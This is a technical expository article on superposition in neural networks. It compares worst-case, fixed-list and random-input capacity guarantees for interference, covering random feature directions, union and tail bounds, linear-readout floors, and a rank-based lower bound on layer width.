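# Worst-case and random-input guarantees on interference in superposition

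## Superposition, interference and what a capacity theorem promises

A neural network uses superposition when one of its layers represents more features than the layer has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, mentioning a dog or asking a question. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. If every feature needed its own neuron, a layer of d neurons could represent at most d features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained small networks that exceeded this limit. The networks could do this because the features were sparse, meaning that only a few were present in any one input.

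Researchers proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties and so make it hard to interpret a network neuron by neuron. In superposition, features share neurons, so reading the value of one feature also picks up traces of the others. This error is called interference. A capacity theorem relates the width of a layer to the number of features it can hold, or compute with, before interference makes the result unreliable. Published theorems give different answers, partly because they guarantee different things. Some cover every input with few enough active features, while others cover only most inputs, under an assumption about how inputs are distributed.

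### Features as directions

The theorems share a simple model of a layer. There are m features, d neurons, and at most k features active (that is, present) on any one input. Features are mostly Boolean here, so feature i has the value xᵢ = 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. It also has a feature direction vᵢ, a vector of d numbers that the network adds to its activations whenever the feature is active. The features present on an input form its active set S, and the activation vector is the sum of their directions:

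a = Σ vⱼ, over all j in S.

The m directions together make up the code. A decoder is any procedure that takes the activation vector a and returns an estimate of each feature's value. The plainest decoder takes the inner product of a with a read-off vector, one for each feature. If all directions have length 1 and each feature's direction doubles as its read-off vector, the result for feature i is

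vᵢ · a = xᵢ + Σ vᵢ · vⱼ, over all j in S other than i.

The first term is the true value and the sum is the interference. Positive interference can make an absent feature look present, and negative interference can hide a feature that is there. Perpendicular directions would not interfere, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d of them, so when m is larger than d, some directions must overlap.

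A feature's read-off vector need not equal the feature's own direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the example of a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose directions overlap in a plane. Reading "cat" with a vector perpendicular to the "happy" direction, and "happy" with a vector perpendicular to the "cat" direction, recovers both values exactly. The inner products between each feature's read-off vector and the other features' directions have to be small. When there are more features than neurons, no choice of read-off vectors makes all these inner products zero, though a good choice can shrink them.

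Researchers often summarize a code's overlaps by its coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length feature directions. If at most k features are active, the interference is at most kμ on an absent feature and (k − 1)μ on an active one. A threshold therefore separates active from absent features whenever kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ. This test is safe but pessimistic, because it is based on the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as the largest and pushes in the harmful direction.

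### Three directions in a plane

The smallest interesting code puts three features into two neurons, with directions at 120 degrees to one another. The inner product of any two is −1/2, so μ = 1/2. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, use it as a worked example, and Elhage and colleagues saw the same triangle emerge in their trained networks. Up to relabelling, there are four cases:

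| Active features | Activation vector | Read-offs of features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | v₁ | 1, −1/2, −1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | v₁ + v₂ = −v₃ | 1/2, 1/2, −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference on the other two is negative, and a ReLU (a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes it, giving the correct values 1, 0, 0. When two features are active, the ReLU returns 1/2, 1/2, 0. The two active values are too low by a half, but a threshold at 1/4 still identifies both features correctly. The coherence test certifies the triangle for k = 1 but fails at k = 2, even though the threshold works there, because the test doesn't account for the signs of the overlaps, which are all negative here.

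When all three features are active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, just as it is when no feature is active. No decoder, however complex, can distinguish these two inputs, because it receives the same vector for both. If both inputs are permitted, no guarantee can cover every input for this code, even though single features can be read from it perfectly.

Collisions of this kind are also the only obstacle for a decoder with unlimited time and exact numbers. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) give the argument that if all permitted inputs have different activation vectors, the decoder can compute the vector for each input in turn until one matches. A real network lacks the time and precision to do this.

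### What a capacity theorem has to fix

Three features fit into two neurons when one feature is active, and also when two are active if a threshold is used, but not when all three are active. The width in a capacity theorem is therefore meaningful only if the theorem specifies the task, the decoder, the permitted error, the bound on k, and the inputs that the guarantee covers.

The task may be to store features so that a decoder can recover their values, or to compute new features from them, which can require a wider layer. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a layer that must make available the logical AND of every pair of input features. For m input features, that is m(m − 1)/2 new features, and the inputs may already be in superposition.

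The choice of decoder matters even with two features in a single neuron, another case that Shi and colleagues work out. Give the features the directions +1 and −1, and let each be active independently with probability p. The neuron's value is then 1, −1 or 0, and a ReLU decoder errs only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². The best linear decoder accounts for half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Much stronger decoders are used in compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that recovers a sparse list of numbers from a small number of linear measurements. These decoders may run a long search for the sparsest list that fits the measurements. The decoder in *Toy Models of Superposition* is much weaker, with only one linear map and one nonlinearity. An impossibility result for the search therefore also applies to the toy network,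 but a guarantee that the search succeeds does not carry over to weaker decoders.

Guarantees also differ in how they measure error. Hänni and colleagues require each read-off to be within a tolerance ε of the true value on every input considered, and they contrast this with the older practice of asking only for a small average error, which allows large errors on some inputs. "Few errors" is also ambiguous. For a layer with many outputs, *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares requiring the expected number of wrong outputs to tend to zero with requiring all outputs to be correct with probability tending to one. The first requirement is stronger. Suppose one draw in a thousand produces a million wrong outputs and the other 999 produce none. The expected number of wrong outputs is then a thousand, although 99.9% of draws are perfect. Errors do cluster like this in their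 setting, because many outputs depend on the same feature's read-off and one bad read-off makes them all wrong.

Authors mean different things by the bound on k. It can mean that at most k features are active, that exactly k are, or that k are active on average, as when each feature is active independently with probability k/m. Under the last definition, some inputs have more than k active features, and the triangle shows the effect a single extra active feature can have.

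### Every active set, a random one, or a list

The inputs covered remain, and here the theorems part ways most sharply. The guarantees compared in the following sections differ in the order of "for all" and "with high probability":

- Worst-case (or uniform) guarantee: there is one code such that, for all active sets of at most k features, the decoder is accurate.
- Random-input guarantee: there is one code such that, with high probability over an active set drawn from a stated distribution, the decoder is accurate.
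- Guarantee for a fixed list of inputs: for all lists of a given length, with high probability over the random draw of a code, the decoder is accurate on every active set in the list.

A larger version of the triangle code separates them. It has 300 features and 200 neurons, with the 200 dimensions split into 100 mutually perpendicular planes and one triangle of features in each plane. Features in different planes do not interfere. A threshold at 1/4 reads every active set of one or two features correctly, so the code meets a worst-case guarantee for k = 2. It fails to meet one for k = 3 because each of the 100 triangles, when fully active, gives the same activation vector as the empty input.

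Of the 4,455,100 ways to choose three features out of 300, only 100 make the decoder fail. If the active set is a uniformly random triple, the decoder therefore fails with probability 1 in 44,551. This random-input guarantee holds for a single fixed code, which need not have been chosen at random.

Now suppose the designer assigns the 300 features to the triangles at random, after someone has written down one particular triple. The chance that the triple lands in a single triangle is again 1 in 44,551. For a list of 100 such triples, adding the chances shows that at least one lands in a single triangle with probability at most 100/44,551, or about 0.2%. This step uses the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. It appears in nearly every proof in this area because it doesn't require the events to be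 independent. But it can overcount, and it becomes useless when the list is too long. Applied to all 4,455,100 triples, it gives a "probability" of at most 100. No better proof would help here, because every possible assignment has exactly 100 bad triples.

A random draw can nonetheless give a worst-case guarantee if we apply the union bound to pairs of directions, which are far fewer than active sets. Edmonds (2024) does this in *Random Superposition*. He chooses a tolerance such that any given pair of random directions overlaps by more than that with probability at most 1/m². There are about m²/2 pairs, so with probability at least one half no pair exceeds the tolerance, and the kμ bound then holds for every active set. For 10,000 features and k = 10, there are about 50 million pairs and roughly 3 × 10³³ active sets. The argument ignores any cancellation between overlaps of opposite sign.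 The next section covers how much extra width this requires.

### Randomness in the weights and randomness in the inputs

"With high probability" can thus refer to randomness in the weights or in the inputs. Randomness in the weights is a tool for the designer of a code, who chooses a distribution and draws the directions from it once. The code is then fixed, so the same active set produces the same interference every time it recurs. Randomness in the inputs is an assumption about the world, and it may be false. Suppose "Christmas", "December" and "snow" land in one triangle of the 300-feature code. The failure rate for random triples is still 1 in 44,551, but the code fails on every text in which just those three features are active.

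Compressed sensing has long distinguished the two kinds of guarantee. *Quantizing Heavy-tailed Data in Statistical Estimation* (2022) calls a guarantee uniform if one random draw works for all signals, and non-uniform if it holds only for a signal fixed before the draw, so that strictly speaking each new signal needs a new draw. Computer scientists call these the "for all" and "for each" models. *Sublinear Time, Measurement-Optimal, Sparse Recovery For All* (2010) explains that the difference matters when an adversary has learned something about the drawn matrix, perhaps just by watching how someone reacts to earlier outputs. The adversary may then be able to construct an input that the matrix sends to zero. In the triangle, that input is the one with all features active.

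Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a result of the "for each" type. For every active set of at most k features, the read-offs are accurate with high probability over the random directions, the feature values and the noise. Vompa describes this as the per-input regime in which networks typically operate. That description seems hasty, because a network uses one set of weights for a great many inputs, while the theorem, taken literally, covers a single active set with freshly drawn directions.

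Two further steps close part of the gap. The union bound extends the result to a list of active sets, and averaging extends it to random inputs. If every active set fails with probability at most one in a million over the draw of the code, then at least 999 codes in 1,000 are accurate on at least 99.9% of inputs. The inputs can follow any distribution that is independent of the draw, so the active sets need not be uniformly random. The calculation by Li and colleagues doesn't depend on uniform sampling either. They draw the active set uniformly, but then fix it as the first k features by symmetry, because with independent random directions all sets of k features are equivalent.

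A random-input guarantee for a particular code needs some checkable property of that code, because random inputs alone do not make interference cancel. Edmonds writes that a fixed code has some bad inputs, but that large interference is rare if either the inputs are random or the code is drawn at random after the inputs are fixed. His proof relies on the overlaps of a random code being positive about as often as negative, so that most of them cancel. In the triangle, where three unit vectors sit 120° apart in a plane, every overlap is −1/2, so any two active features put −1 of interference on the third.

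*Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) presents a theorem of this form, in which the matrix must have small coherence and a small spectral norm (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector). It also assumes that, in the input, all active sets of size k are equally likely and active values are positive as often as negative. Boolean features violate the sign assumption because their active value is always 1. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that treating the active sets of real signals as random is hard to justify rigorously.

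A theorem's wording can obscure what its probability is taken over. Hänni and colleagues have one result that holds on all sufficiently sparse inputs and another that holds on "all but a negligible fraction" of them. A fraction gives every permitted input the same weight, so the second result is a random-input guarantee under the uniform distribution, and the excluded inputs could include combinations that are common in actual text. In trained networks, the code and the input are also no longer independent, because training sets the feature directions in response to the inputs. This dependence can help or harm. Training may move apart the directions of features that often occur together, or it may leave a collision in place because the active set that triggers it rarely occurs.

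## Random feature directions read by inner products

Random directions give the simplest code to analyse. The designer draws each of the m feature directions vᵢ independently and uniformly from the unit vectors in d dimensions. The decoder takes the inner product of the activation vector with vᵢ and marks feature i as present if the result is at least 1/2. The example throughout has d = 4,096 neurons and m = 1,000,000 features.

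### One pair of directions

The inner product of a random unit vector u and a fixed unit vector v in d dimensions has mean zero and a typical size (root mean square) of 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, at a width of 4,096. If the coordinate axes are rotated so that v lies along the first one, the inner product is the first coordinate of u. This coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is zero. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. In high dimensions, the distribution of the inner product is close to normal.

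A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and the largest overlap among that many is far above the typical one. To cover all pairs at once, Edmonds chooses the tolerance δ = √(4 ln m / d). In the example, δ is 0.116, or 7.4 times the typical overlap, and the coherence μ is at most δ with probability at least one half.

### Random active sets and chosen ones

The interference on feature i is at most kμ, but it is usually far smaller. For a fixed code, feature i has 999,999 overlaps with the other features. About half are positive and half negative, and their average is very close to zero. When the active set is random, the interference is the sum of k overlaps drawn at random from this list. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and because their variances add, the sum has a typical size of √(k/d).

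Someone who knows the code can instead choose the k active features best aligned with feature i. A random set of eight active features puts interference of about √8/64 = 0.044 on feature i. For the eight best-aligned features, the normal approximation predicts overlaps 4.3 to 4.9 times the typical size. These add up to about 0.56, enough to make the decoder report feature i when it is absent. Nearly every feature in the code has such a set of eight.

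In general, the k largest overlaps in such a list are each about √(2 ln(m/k)/d), so an active set chosen to include them produces interference that grows in proportion to k. The ceiling kμ grows at the same rate and is too high by a factor of less than two in the example. To keep interference below a fixed threshold for every active set, a random code needs a width that grows roughly as k². For random active sets, a width proportional to k is enough if m stays fixed. Garg and colleagues prove that nearly the same k² growth applies to any code with any linear decoder.

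### From one read-off to a million

A typical size of √(k/d) doesn't give a guarantee, because the decoder has to get a million read-offs right at once. A guarantee also depends on how likely a large deviation is.

Write I for the interference on one feature. For any positive number λ, the average of exp(λ × overlap) over the random draw is at most exp(λ²/(2d)). Once vᵢ is fixed, its overlaps with the other directions are independent, so for k active features the averages multiply, and the average of exp(λI) is at most exp(kλ²/(2d)). Whenever I is at least t, exp(λI) is at least exp(λt). The probability of this is therefore at most exp(kλ²/(2d) − λt). The choice λ = dt/k makes the bound smallest and gives

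P(I ≥ t) ≤ exp(−dt²/(2k)), which is exp(−d/(8k)) for t = 1/2.

An absent feature is misread only if its interference is at least +1/2, and a present one only if its interference is below −1/2, so a one-sided bound is enough for each feature. Vompa proves the two-sided bound, which has an extra factor of 2. The proof also covers non-Boolean features, whose values can be any numbers between −1 and 1 and can depend on one another but not on the code. A threshold then works only if the weakest active feature is large enough to distinguish from the interference. Other noise in the activations reduces the margin between the two.

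With 27 active features, a single read-off fails with probability at most 6 × 10⁻⁹. By the union bound, the chance that any of the million read-offs fails is then at most 0.6%. The bound m × exp(−d/(8k)) stays below 1 as long as

k < d/(8 ln m),

which is 37 in the example. The logarithm is the price of having m chances to fail.

Edmonds also arrives at a width proportional to k log m, but by a looser argument. His lemma bounds the error of one read-off by kδ in every case, and by cδ√k with probability at least 1 − exp(−c²/2), for any c. The second bound accounts for sign cancellation but treats every overlap as being as large as the tolerance δ. For k = 27 and c = 3 it allows an error of 1.8, while the typical error is about 0.08. Covering a million read-offs at once would require c of about 5.3, and the bound would then exceed 1/2 even with one active feature. Edmonds keeps c constant,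 which leaves a fraction exp(−c²/2) of the read-offs outside the guarantee, or about 11,000 of the million features when c = 3. His growth rate is still correct for error-free reading, because the calculation above gives the same rate with every feature covered.

The same confusion appeared in an online forum discussion about the drawbacks of superposition. The original post treated √(8 ln m / d), a bound on the worst overlap, as the typical overlap. It multiplied this by √k for k active features and concluded that k must stay below d/(8 ln m). A commenter objected that the typical overlap is 1/√d, so the limit should be k < d, with no logarithm. The post's author agreed that the post had confused the worst and typical overlaps, but wasn't sure which one mattered for a real network.

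The commenter is right that, for a single read-off, interference reaches the size of the signal only when k is about d. But a decoder for a million features would make many errors at a much smaller k. With 1,000 active features, about 156,000 absent ones would read as present at a threshold of 1/2. Requiring every read-off to be right puts the logarithm back into the limit on k. At this threshold, the limit matches the post's original formula, although the 8 appears in both by coincidence.

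Another commenter tried the formula on 100 features in 100 neurons. It allows only 2.7 active features, while perpendicular directions would allow all 100. These results are consistent if the formula is read as a sufficient condition for random directions, not a limit on what a better code can do.

### One active set, a list, or all of them

The same tail bound also covers many inputs at once. If a guarantee depends on E separate read-offs all being correct, the union bound requires k < d/(8 ln E). E is m for one active set and mN for a list of N active sets. The example takes N = 10¹³, roughly the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text of a large language model. To cover all active sets of size k, E is m times the number of ways to choose k features from m.

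| Inputs covered | Events in the union bound | Largest k at d = 4,096 | Width needed for k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One active set, random or fixed in advance | 10⁶ | 37 | 5,500 |
| A list of 10¹³ active sets | 10¹⁹ | 11 | 17,500 |
| Every active set | 8 × 10³³ at k = 5 | 5 | 222,000 |
| Every active set, using kμ < 1/2 | 5 × 10¹¹ pairs | 4 | 553,000 |

The limits in the first three rows are the largest k for which the union bound stays below 1, so the guarantee may be very weak at the limit itself. Requiring at most a 1% chance of any error lowers these limits to 27, 10 and 5. The tail bound is also somewhat loose. Under the normal approximation, a random active set of 37 features causes an error about 7% of the time, and the error rate reaches 1% at k = 32 rather than 27. Vompa tested this approximation in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials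 for each setting. The approximation came close to the observed failure rate as failures became rare, down to 0.25%, the lowest rate that 40,000 trials could measure reliably.

Increasing the number of inputs from one to ten trillion multiplies the number of events E by 10¹³ but lowers the limit only from 37 to 11, because the limit depends on the logarithm of E. When the guarantee must cover all active sets, log E grows almost in proportion to k, which is why k² appears in the required width. Between k = 5 and k = 6, the union bound on the chance that any active set fails jumps from 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to above 100, where it guarantees nothing.

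A better proof could raise the limit of 5 only slightly, because a chosen set of eight features already makes the decoder fail. The true worst-case limit of this code is almost certainly 5, 6 or 7. The coherence certificate comes close to that limit by checking only pairs of features.

A decoder that may fail on a small fraction of inputs can handle more active features. With k = 20, it fails on each input with probability at most 8 in a million, so on average it misreads at most about 76 million of the 10¹³ inputs on the list. That rate would be acceptable for many purposes, and 20 is twice the number of active features allowed when the whole list must be read correctly with 99% probability.

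### What a list fixed in advance allows

The list bound holds for any active sets, even ones written by an adversary, as long as they were chosen without seeing the code. The sets may share features; for example, they may all contain "Christmas" and "December". The proof fixes the list, draws the directions and relies on the signs of the new overlaps to cancel, so it needs no probability distribution over inputs. Because natural features are correlated, the bound suits natural text better than a theorem about uniformly random active sets does.

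However, the inputs must be independent of the code. With 99% probability, a random code correctly reads all of ten trillion ten-feature active sets chosen before the code is drawn, but a single eight-feature set chosen afterward can cause an error. Training breaks this independence, and so does text that a language model generates itself, because that text depends on the model's weights.

Edmonds considers another code that shows how little coherence tells us about errors on random inputs. Each random direction represents two features, one along it and one opposite to it, so 500,000 directions carry a million features. A pair causes an error only when both its features are active, as with the two features that shared a neuron in the previous section. The coherence is 1, the largest possible value, and the worst-case guarantee already fails at k = 2.

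A random active set of 27 features has only a 0.035% chance of containing such a pair, so the bound on its failure rate barely rises above 0.6%. The list guarantee no longer holds, because if the designer pairs the features at random, about 450 million of ten trillion active sets of size ten will contain a pair on average. Pairing features would be harmless if the designer knew which ones never occur together and paired those.

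### A floor under linear reading

The typical interference of √(k/d) came from random directions read with those same directions. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery in Computation in Superposition*, show that better directions and read-off vectors can hardly reduce it. The theorem appears in the first version of the paper, from May 2026. It allows any code and any read-off vectors rᵢ, with the single condition that each read-off responds to its own feature with exactly 1, so that rᵢ · vᵢ = 1. The cross-talk from feature j to feature i is rᵢ · vⱼ. Averaged over all ordered pairs of different features, the squared cross-talk is at least

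(m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

The proof uses the m × m matrix M whose entries are the inner products rᵢ · vⱼ. The read-off vectors and directions have d coordinates, so M has rank at most d. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its trace (the sum of the diagonal) is m.

A matrix of rank d has at most d nonzero singular values, and its trace is at most their sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √d times the square root of the sum of their squares. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Since M has trace m, m² is at most d times the sum of its squared entries. The diagonal contributes m to that sum, so the off-diagonal entries contribute at least m²/d − m. Dividing by the m(m − 1) off-diagonal positions gives the floor on their mean square.

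In the example, the floor is 0.000243. Random directions average 1/d, or 0.000244, which is within half a percent of the floor. A designer can reduce the few largest overlaps of a random code but can barely reduce the average.

The condition rᵢ · vᵢ = 1 prevents a read-off vector from reducing cross-talk by shrinking towards zero, which would also remove almost all the signal. Shi and colleagues drop this condition and show that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, a linear decoder's squared error averaged over the features is at least (m − d)/m of their variance. The decoder therefore explains at most d/m of the variance, which is 0.4% in the example.

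A code can also reach the floor and still be unreliable. The 100 triangles of the previous section, with 300 features in 200 neurons, have a mean squared overlap of 1/598, which is the floor for that size. Yet the empty input and every fully active triangle produce the same activation vector. A later version of the paper by Borobia and colleagues gives a worse example that also reaches the floor. Two features share each of d perpendicular directions, so no decoder can tell the features in a pair apart.

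The largest squared cross-talk is at least the average, so the floor on the average also limits the coherence certificate. In the example, μ is at least 0.0156 for any code, so the condition kμ < 1/2 cannot certify more than 32 active features. More generally, Shi and colleagues conclude that when there are at least twice as many features as neurons, certifying an error of at most ε this way requires a width of at least order k²/ε². Another method of proof might still give a guarantee for every active set at a smaller width.

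### Large errors, correct answers

The floor also limits how small the error can be on random inputs. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability p = k/m. The variance of the interference on feature i is p(1 − p) times the sum of its squared cross-talk from the other features. Averaged over features, this variance is at least p(1 − p)(m − d)/d, which is close to k/d when k is much smaller than m and m is much larger than d. The typical error of any linear read-off with unit response is therefore at least about √(k/d), the size already found for random directions. The argument depends on independence, and correlations between features can lower the error.

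With k = 27, thresholding the read-offs at 1/2 identifies a random active set of 27 features without a single mistake at least 99.4% of the time, even though the read-offs have a large mean squared error. That error is about 0.0066, roughly 240 times the k/m = 0.000027 of a decoder that always outputs zero. It comes from small deviations across a million features, nearly all of them absent, and the threshold removes these deviations. Poor linear reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a layer has lost its features.

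Borobia and colleagues state this contrast as a theorem for m = d² features. If the directions are drawn at random and the active set uniformly at random, a threshold at 1/2 recovers the whole active set with probability at least 1 − d⁻¹⁰, provided that d is large enough and k is at most a constant times d/log d. With the same number of features, every linear read-off with unit response has a mean squared error at least of order k/d. For a guarantee over every active set, their coherence argument allows k to grow only as √(d/log d).

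The theorem does not specify its constant, but the tail bound used above gives concrete limits for d = 4,096 neurons. With d² features, nearly 17 million, it allows 24 active features at a failure rate of 1%, compared with 27 for one million features. The limit falls to 5 if the failure rate must be d⁻¹⁰, which is below 10⁻³⁶ at this width. Most of the drop from 27 to 5 comes from the stricter failure rate rather than the extra features.

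The May 2026 version compares threshold recovery for active sets of a fixed size with linear error when each feature is active independently. The later version uses fixed-size active sets for both and reaches the same conclusion. In both versions, the recovery result, like the list bound, holds for any active set chosen before the code is drawn, whether or not the set is uniformly random.

The later version also states that the probability is over the draw of both the code and the active set, so the theorem does not guarantee anything about a particular trained code. According to that version, a similar result for a fixed code would need bounds on both its coherence and the sum of the absolute overlaps between each feature and all the others. Some such condition is necessary. If a code's directions all leaned slightly the same way, with an average overlap of 0.02, then 27 random active features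 would put about 0.54 of interference on a typical absent feature. A threshold at 1/2 would then fail on most inputs, even though no single overlap need be large.

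## One linear map for every sparse input

When each feature is read by an inner product with its own direction, a random code needs roughly k² neurons to handle every input with at most k active features. Garg and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, every code needs this many neurons for the same guarantee, even if the linear decoder reads features with vectors other than their own directions.

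### Representing a feature and reading it

In their framework, a feature is a function that assigns a number to each input text, so it exists whether or not a network represents it. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a read-off vector rᵢ whose inner product with the activations is within ε of the feature's value, for every input in a specified set. Elhage and colleagues had treated linear accessibility as a consequence of linear representation.

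The two features that share one neuron, with directions +1 and −1, are a counterexample even if at most one is active at a time. A linear read-off for the first feature can only multiply the neuron's value by a number c. The result should be close to 1 when the first feature is active and close to 0 when the second is active, but it is c in the first case and −c in the second. No c brings both errors below 1/2.

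Steering a language model by adding a direction to its activations relies on linear representation, while training a linear probe to detect a feature relies on linear accessibility.

To measure capacity, Garg and colleagues ask for both properties on all k-sparse inputs. There must be one pair of d × m matrices, A with the feature directions as columns and B with the read-off vectors, such that

‖BᵀAz − z‖∞ < ε for every z in [−1, 1]^m with at most k nonzero entries.

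The left side is the largest error among the m read-offs, so this is a worst-case guarantee that covers every feature.

### The two theorems

For fixed ε, the upper bound on the width needed is of order k² log m. Garg and colleagues prove it with the same coherence certificate as before. They fill A with random entries of ±1/√d, set B equal to A, and make d large enough that every overlap is below ε/k. Just over 4k² ln m / ε² neurons suffice, which is the 553,000 found earlier for a million features, k = 50 and ε = 1/2.

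For fixed k, the number of features grows exponentially with the width. Garg and colleagues, who presented the work at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, take this as theoretical evidence for superposition. But the exponent shrinks quickly as k grows. With 4,096 neurons and ε = 1/2, their construction holds about 6 × 10²⁷ features at k = 2, 9 million at k = 4, 28,000 at k = 5, and only about 1,200 at k = 6, which is fewer than the number of neurons.

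The lower bound shows that most of this loss is unavoidable. If ε > √5 · k^(3/2)/√m, the width must be at least of order

(k²/log k) · log(m/k),

with a constant that depends on ε. The two bounds differ by little more than a factor of log k.

The condition on ε means that m > 5k³/ε². For a million features, this allows k up to 36 at ε = 1/2 and up to 12 at ε = 0.1. Garg and colleagues consider the condition harmless because they mainly have in mind k of order log m, which is about 14 for a million features. Some condition of this kind is necessary because m neurons always suffice for m features, and without it the bound would exceed m for large enough k. The tolerance ε also needs an upper limit, because read-off vectors of zero would meet the requirement for any ε above 1. Shi and colleagues therefore restate the theorem for a fixed ε below 1/2, with k at least 2 and at most of order log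 m, and m large enough.

### From low rank to a harmful input

The proof uses the matrix M from the lower bound on cross-talk. Its entry in row i and column j is rᵢ · vⱼ, the response of feature i's read-off to feature j, and its rank is at most d. If the requirement holds, each diagonal entry of M must be within ε of 1, because the input may have only one active feature. Any k other entries in row i must add up to less than ε in absolute value, because feature i may be absent from the input. The proof shows that M cannot meet both conditions when d is small.

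M resembles the identity matrix, which has full rank, so its own rank cannot be very low. Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, makes this precise. Take an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and no other entry larger than η in absolute value, where 1/√n ≤ η < 1/2. Its rank is at least

c log n / (η² log(1/η))

for some constant c. The trace argument behind the floor on cross-talk gives only about 1/η² for large n. To gain the factor that grows with n, Alon raises every entry of the matrix to a power p. The ones stay as they are, and the other entries shrink to at most η^p. With p close to log n / (2 log(1/η)), they are small enough for the trace argument to give the new matrix a rank of about n/2 or more.

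Raising each entry to the p-th power also puts an upper limit on the new matrix's rank. If the original matrix has rank d, its entries are inner products of vectors with d coordinates. The p-th power of such an inner product is itself an inner product, between vectors that list all products of p coordinates. The new rank is therefore at most the number of those products. That number reaches n/2 only if d is about as large as the bound. The original matrix need not be symmetric, because averaging it with its transpose at most doubles its rank.

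Applying this bound to M once would reveal only one large entry. To cause an error alone, that entry would have to exceed ε, and a width of order log m is enough to prevent this for any k. Garg and colleagues instead look for entries above ε/k, because k of them together cause an equally large error.

Two features form an interfering pair if the read-off of either one responds to the other by more than ε/k. For any set of s = m/(4k + 1) features, the submatrix of M containing only their rows and columns has rank at most d. If the set contained no interfering pair, Alon's bound would require d to be at least of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k). So when d is below that order, every set of s features contains an interfering pair. The theorem's condition on ε comes from this step, because Alon's bound applies only when η is at least 1/√n.

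Turán's theorem, a classical result in graph theory, gives the smallest number of interfering pairs for which every set of s features contains at least one. The arrangement that reaches this minimum divides the features into s − 1 clusters of almost equal size and makes every pair within a cluster interfere. Each cluster has about 4k + 1 members, so each feature interferes with about 4k others. In total there are at least 2km interfering pairs.

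Each pair contributes at least one large entry to M. M has m rows, so some row i contains at least 2k large entries, and by the pigeonhole principle at least k of these have the same sign. Suppose the k corresponding features are active and feature i is off. The read-off for feature i should be within ε of zero, but it is the sum of k contributions of the same sign, each larger than ε/k in magnitude. The sum therefore exceeds ε in magnitude, a contradiction.

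For a million features and k = 8, the count is 16 million interfering pairs, or about one pair in 31,000. A code can therefore show almost no interference in a random sample of pairs and still fail on some input.

This theorem does not need the same-sign step. The requirement allows values of −1, so an input could combine k interferers of either sign by choosing the sign of each value. But the step gives an input whose active features all have the value 1, so the proof also covers Boolean features.

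### How often the harmful input occurs

The proof identifies a failing input, in which k active features all push the read-off of one absent feature in the same direction. Anyone who knows the feature directions and read-off vectors can find such inputs by adding up the k largest positive entries in each row of M. Computing M for a million features in 4,096 neurons takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, which is a modest amount for current hardware.

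Random inputs rarely activate a harmful set of features. If all sets of eight out of a million features are equally likely, a particular set has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The theorem guarantees only one harmful set, so its lower bound on the failure rate is no higher than this. A random code has many more harmful sets, at least nearly one for every feature. Even so, the tail bound for random directions puts the chance that eight random features cause any error below 2 × 10⁻²², averaged over draws of the code, so ten trillion random inputs would almost certainly include no failures.

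This changes little when features are popular, as long as they occur independently. If each of the eight were active on 1% of inputs, all eight would be active together on one input in 10¹⁶. Correlation can change it completely, as it did for "Christmas", "December" and "snow", because the theorem doesn't rule out a harmful set made up of features from one topic.

### Separate vectors for writing and reading

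Looking for large overlaps among the feature directions yields a lower bound if each feature's direction is also its read-off vector, but the approach does not work in general, and Garg and colleagues construct codes that are counterexamples. A slightly simplified version starts with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ and adds two neurons. Every feature direction has the value λ in the first extra neuron and 0 in the second, while every read-off vector has 0 in the first and λ in the second.

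The extra coordinates contribute nothing to the inner product of a read-off vector with a feature direction, so rᵢ · vⱼ is still cᵢ · cⱼ and the interference is unchanged. However, with λ near 10, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.99, as do any two read-off vectors, while the cosine between a feature's direction and its own read-off vector is only 0.01. This code would fail a coherence test on its directions, even though it reads features as accurately as the original code.

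The lower bound still holds with this freedom, because the proof uses only the rank, the diagonal entries, and the sizes of the off-diagonal entries of M. The rank is at most d however the feature directions and read-off vectors are chosen.

The odd geometry also requires long vectors. In the example, all the vectors have length 10, so a read-off magnifies noise in the activations ten times as much as one of length 1 would. Garg and colleagues prove that if no vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's direction and its read-off vector is at least (1 − ε)/γ². As γ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, these two vectors must align, and the directions of different features must become perpendicular. Garg and colleagues suggest that distinguishing feature directions from read-off vectors clears up a confusion about sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split activations into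 a sparse sum of learned directions. A sparse autoencoder learns one set of vectors for reading features and another for rebuilding the activations, and neither set has to be the "true" one.

### Boolean features and thresholds

A network doesn't need small errors if it only has to tell present features from absent ones. Garg and colleagues drop this requirement in their Theorem 12. Features are Boolean, each feature has its own threshold tᵢ, and the read-off must exceed tᵢ exactly when the feature is present. A present feature could read 0.7 on one input and 40 on another. The required width is still at least of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k).

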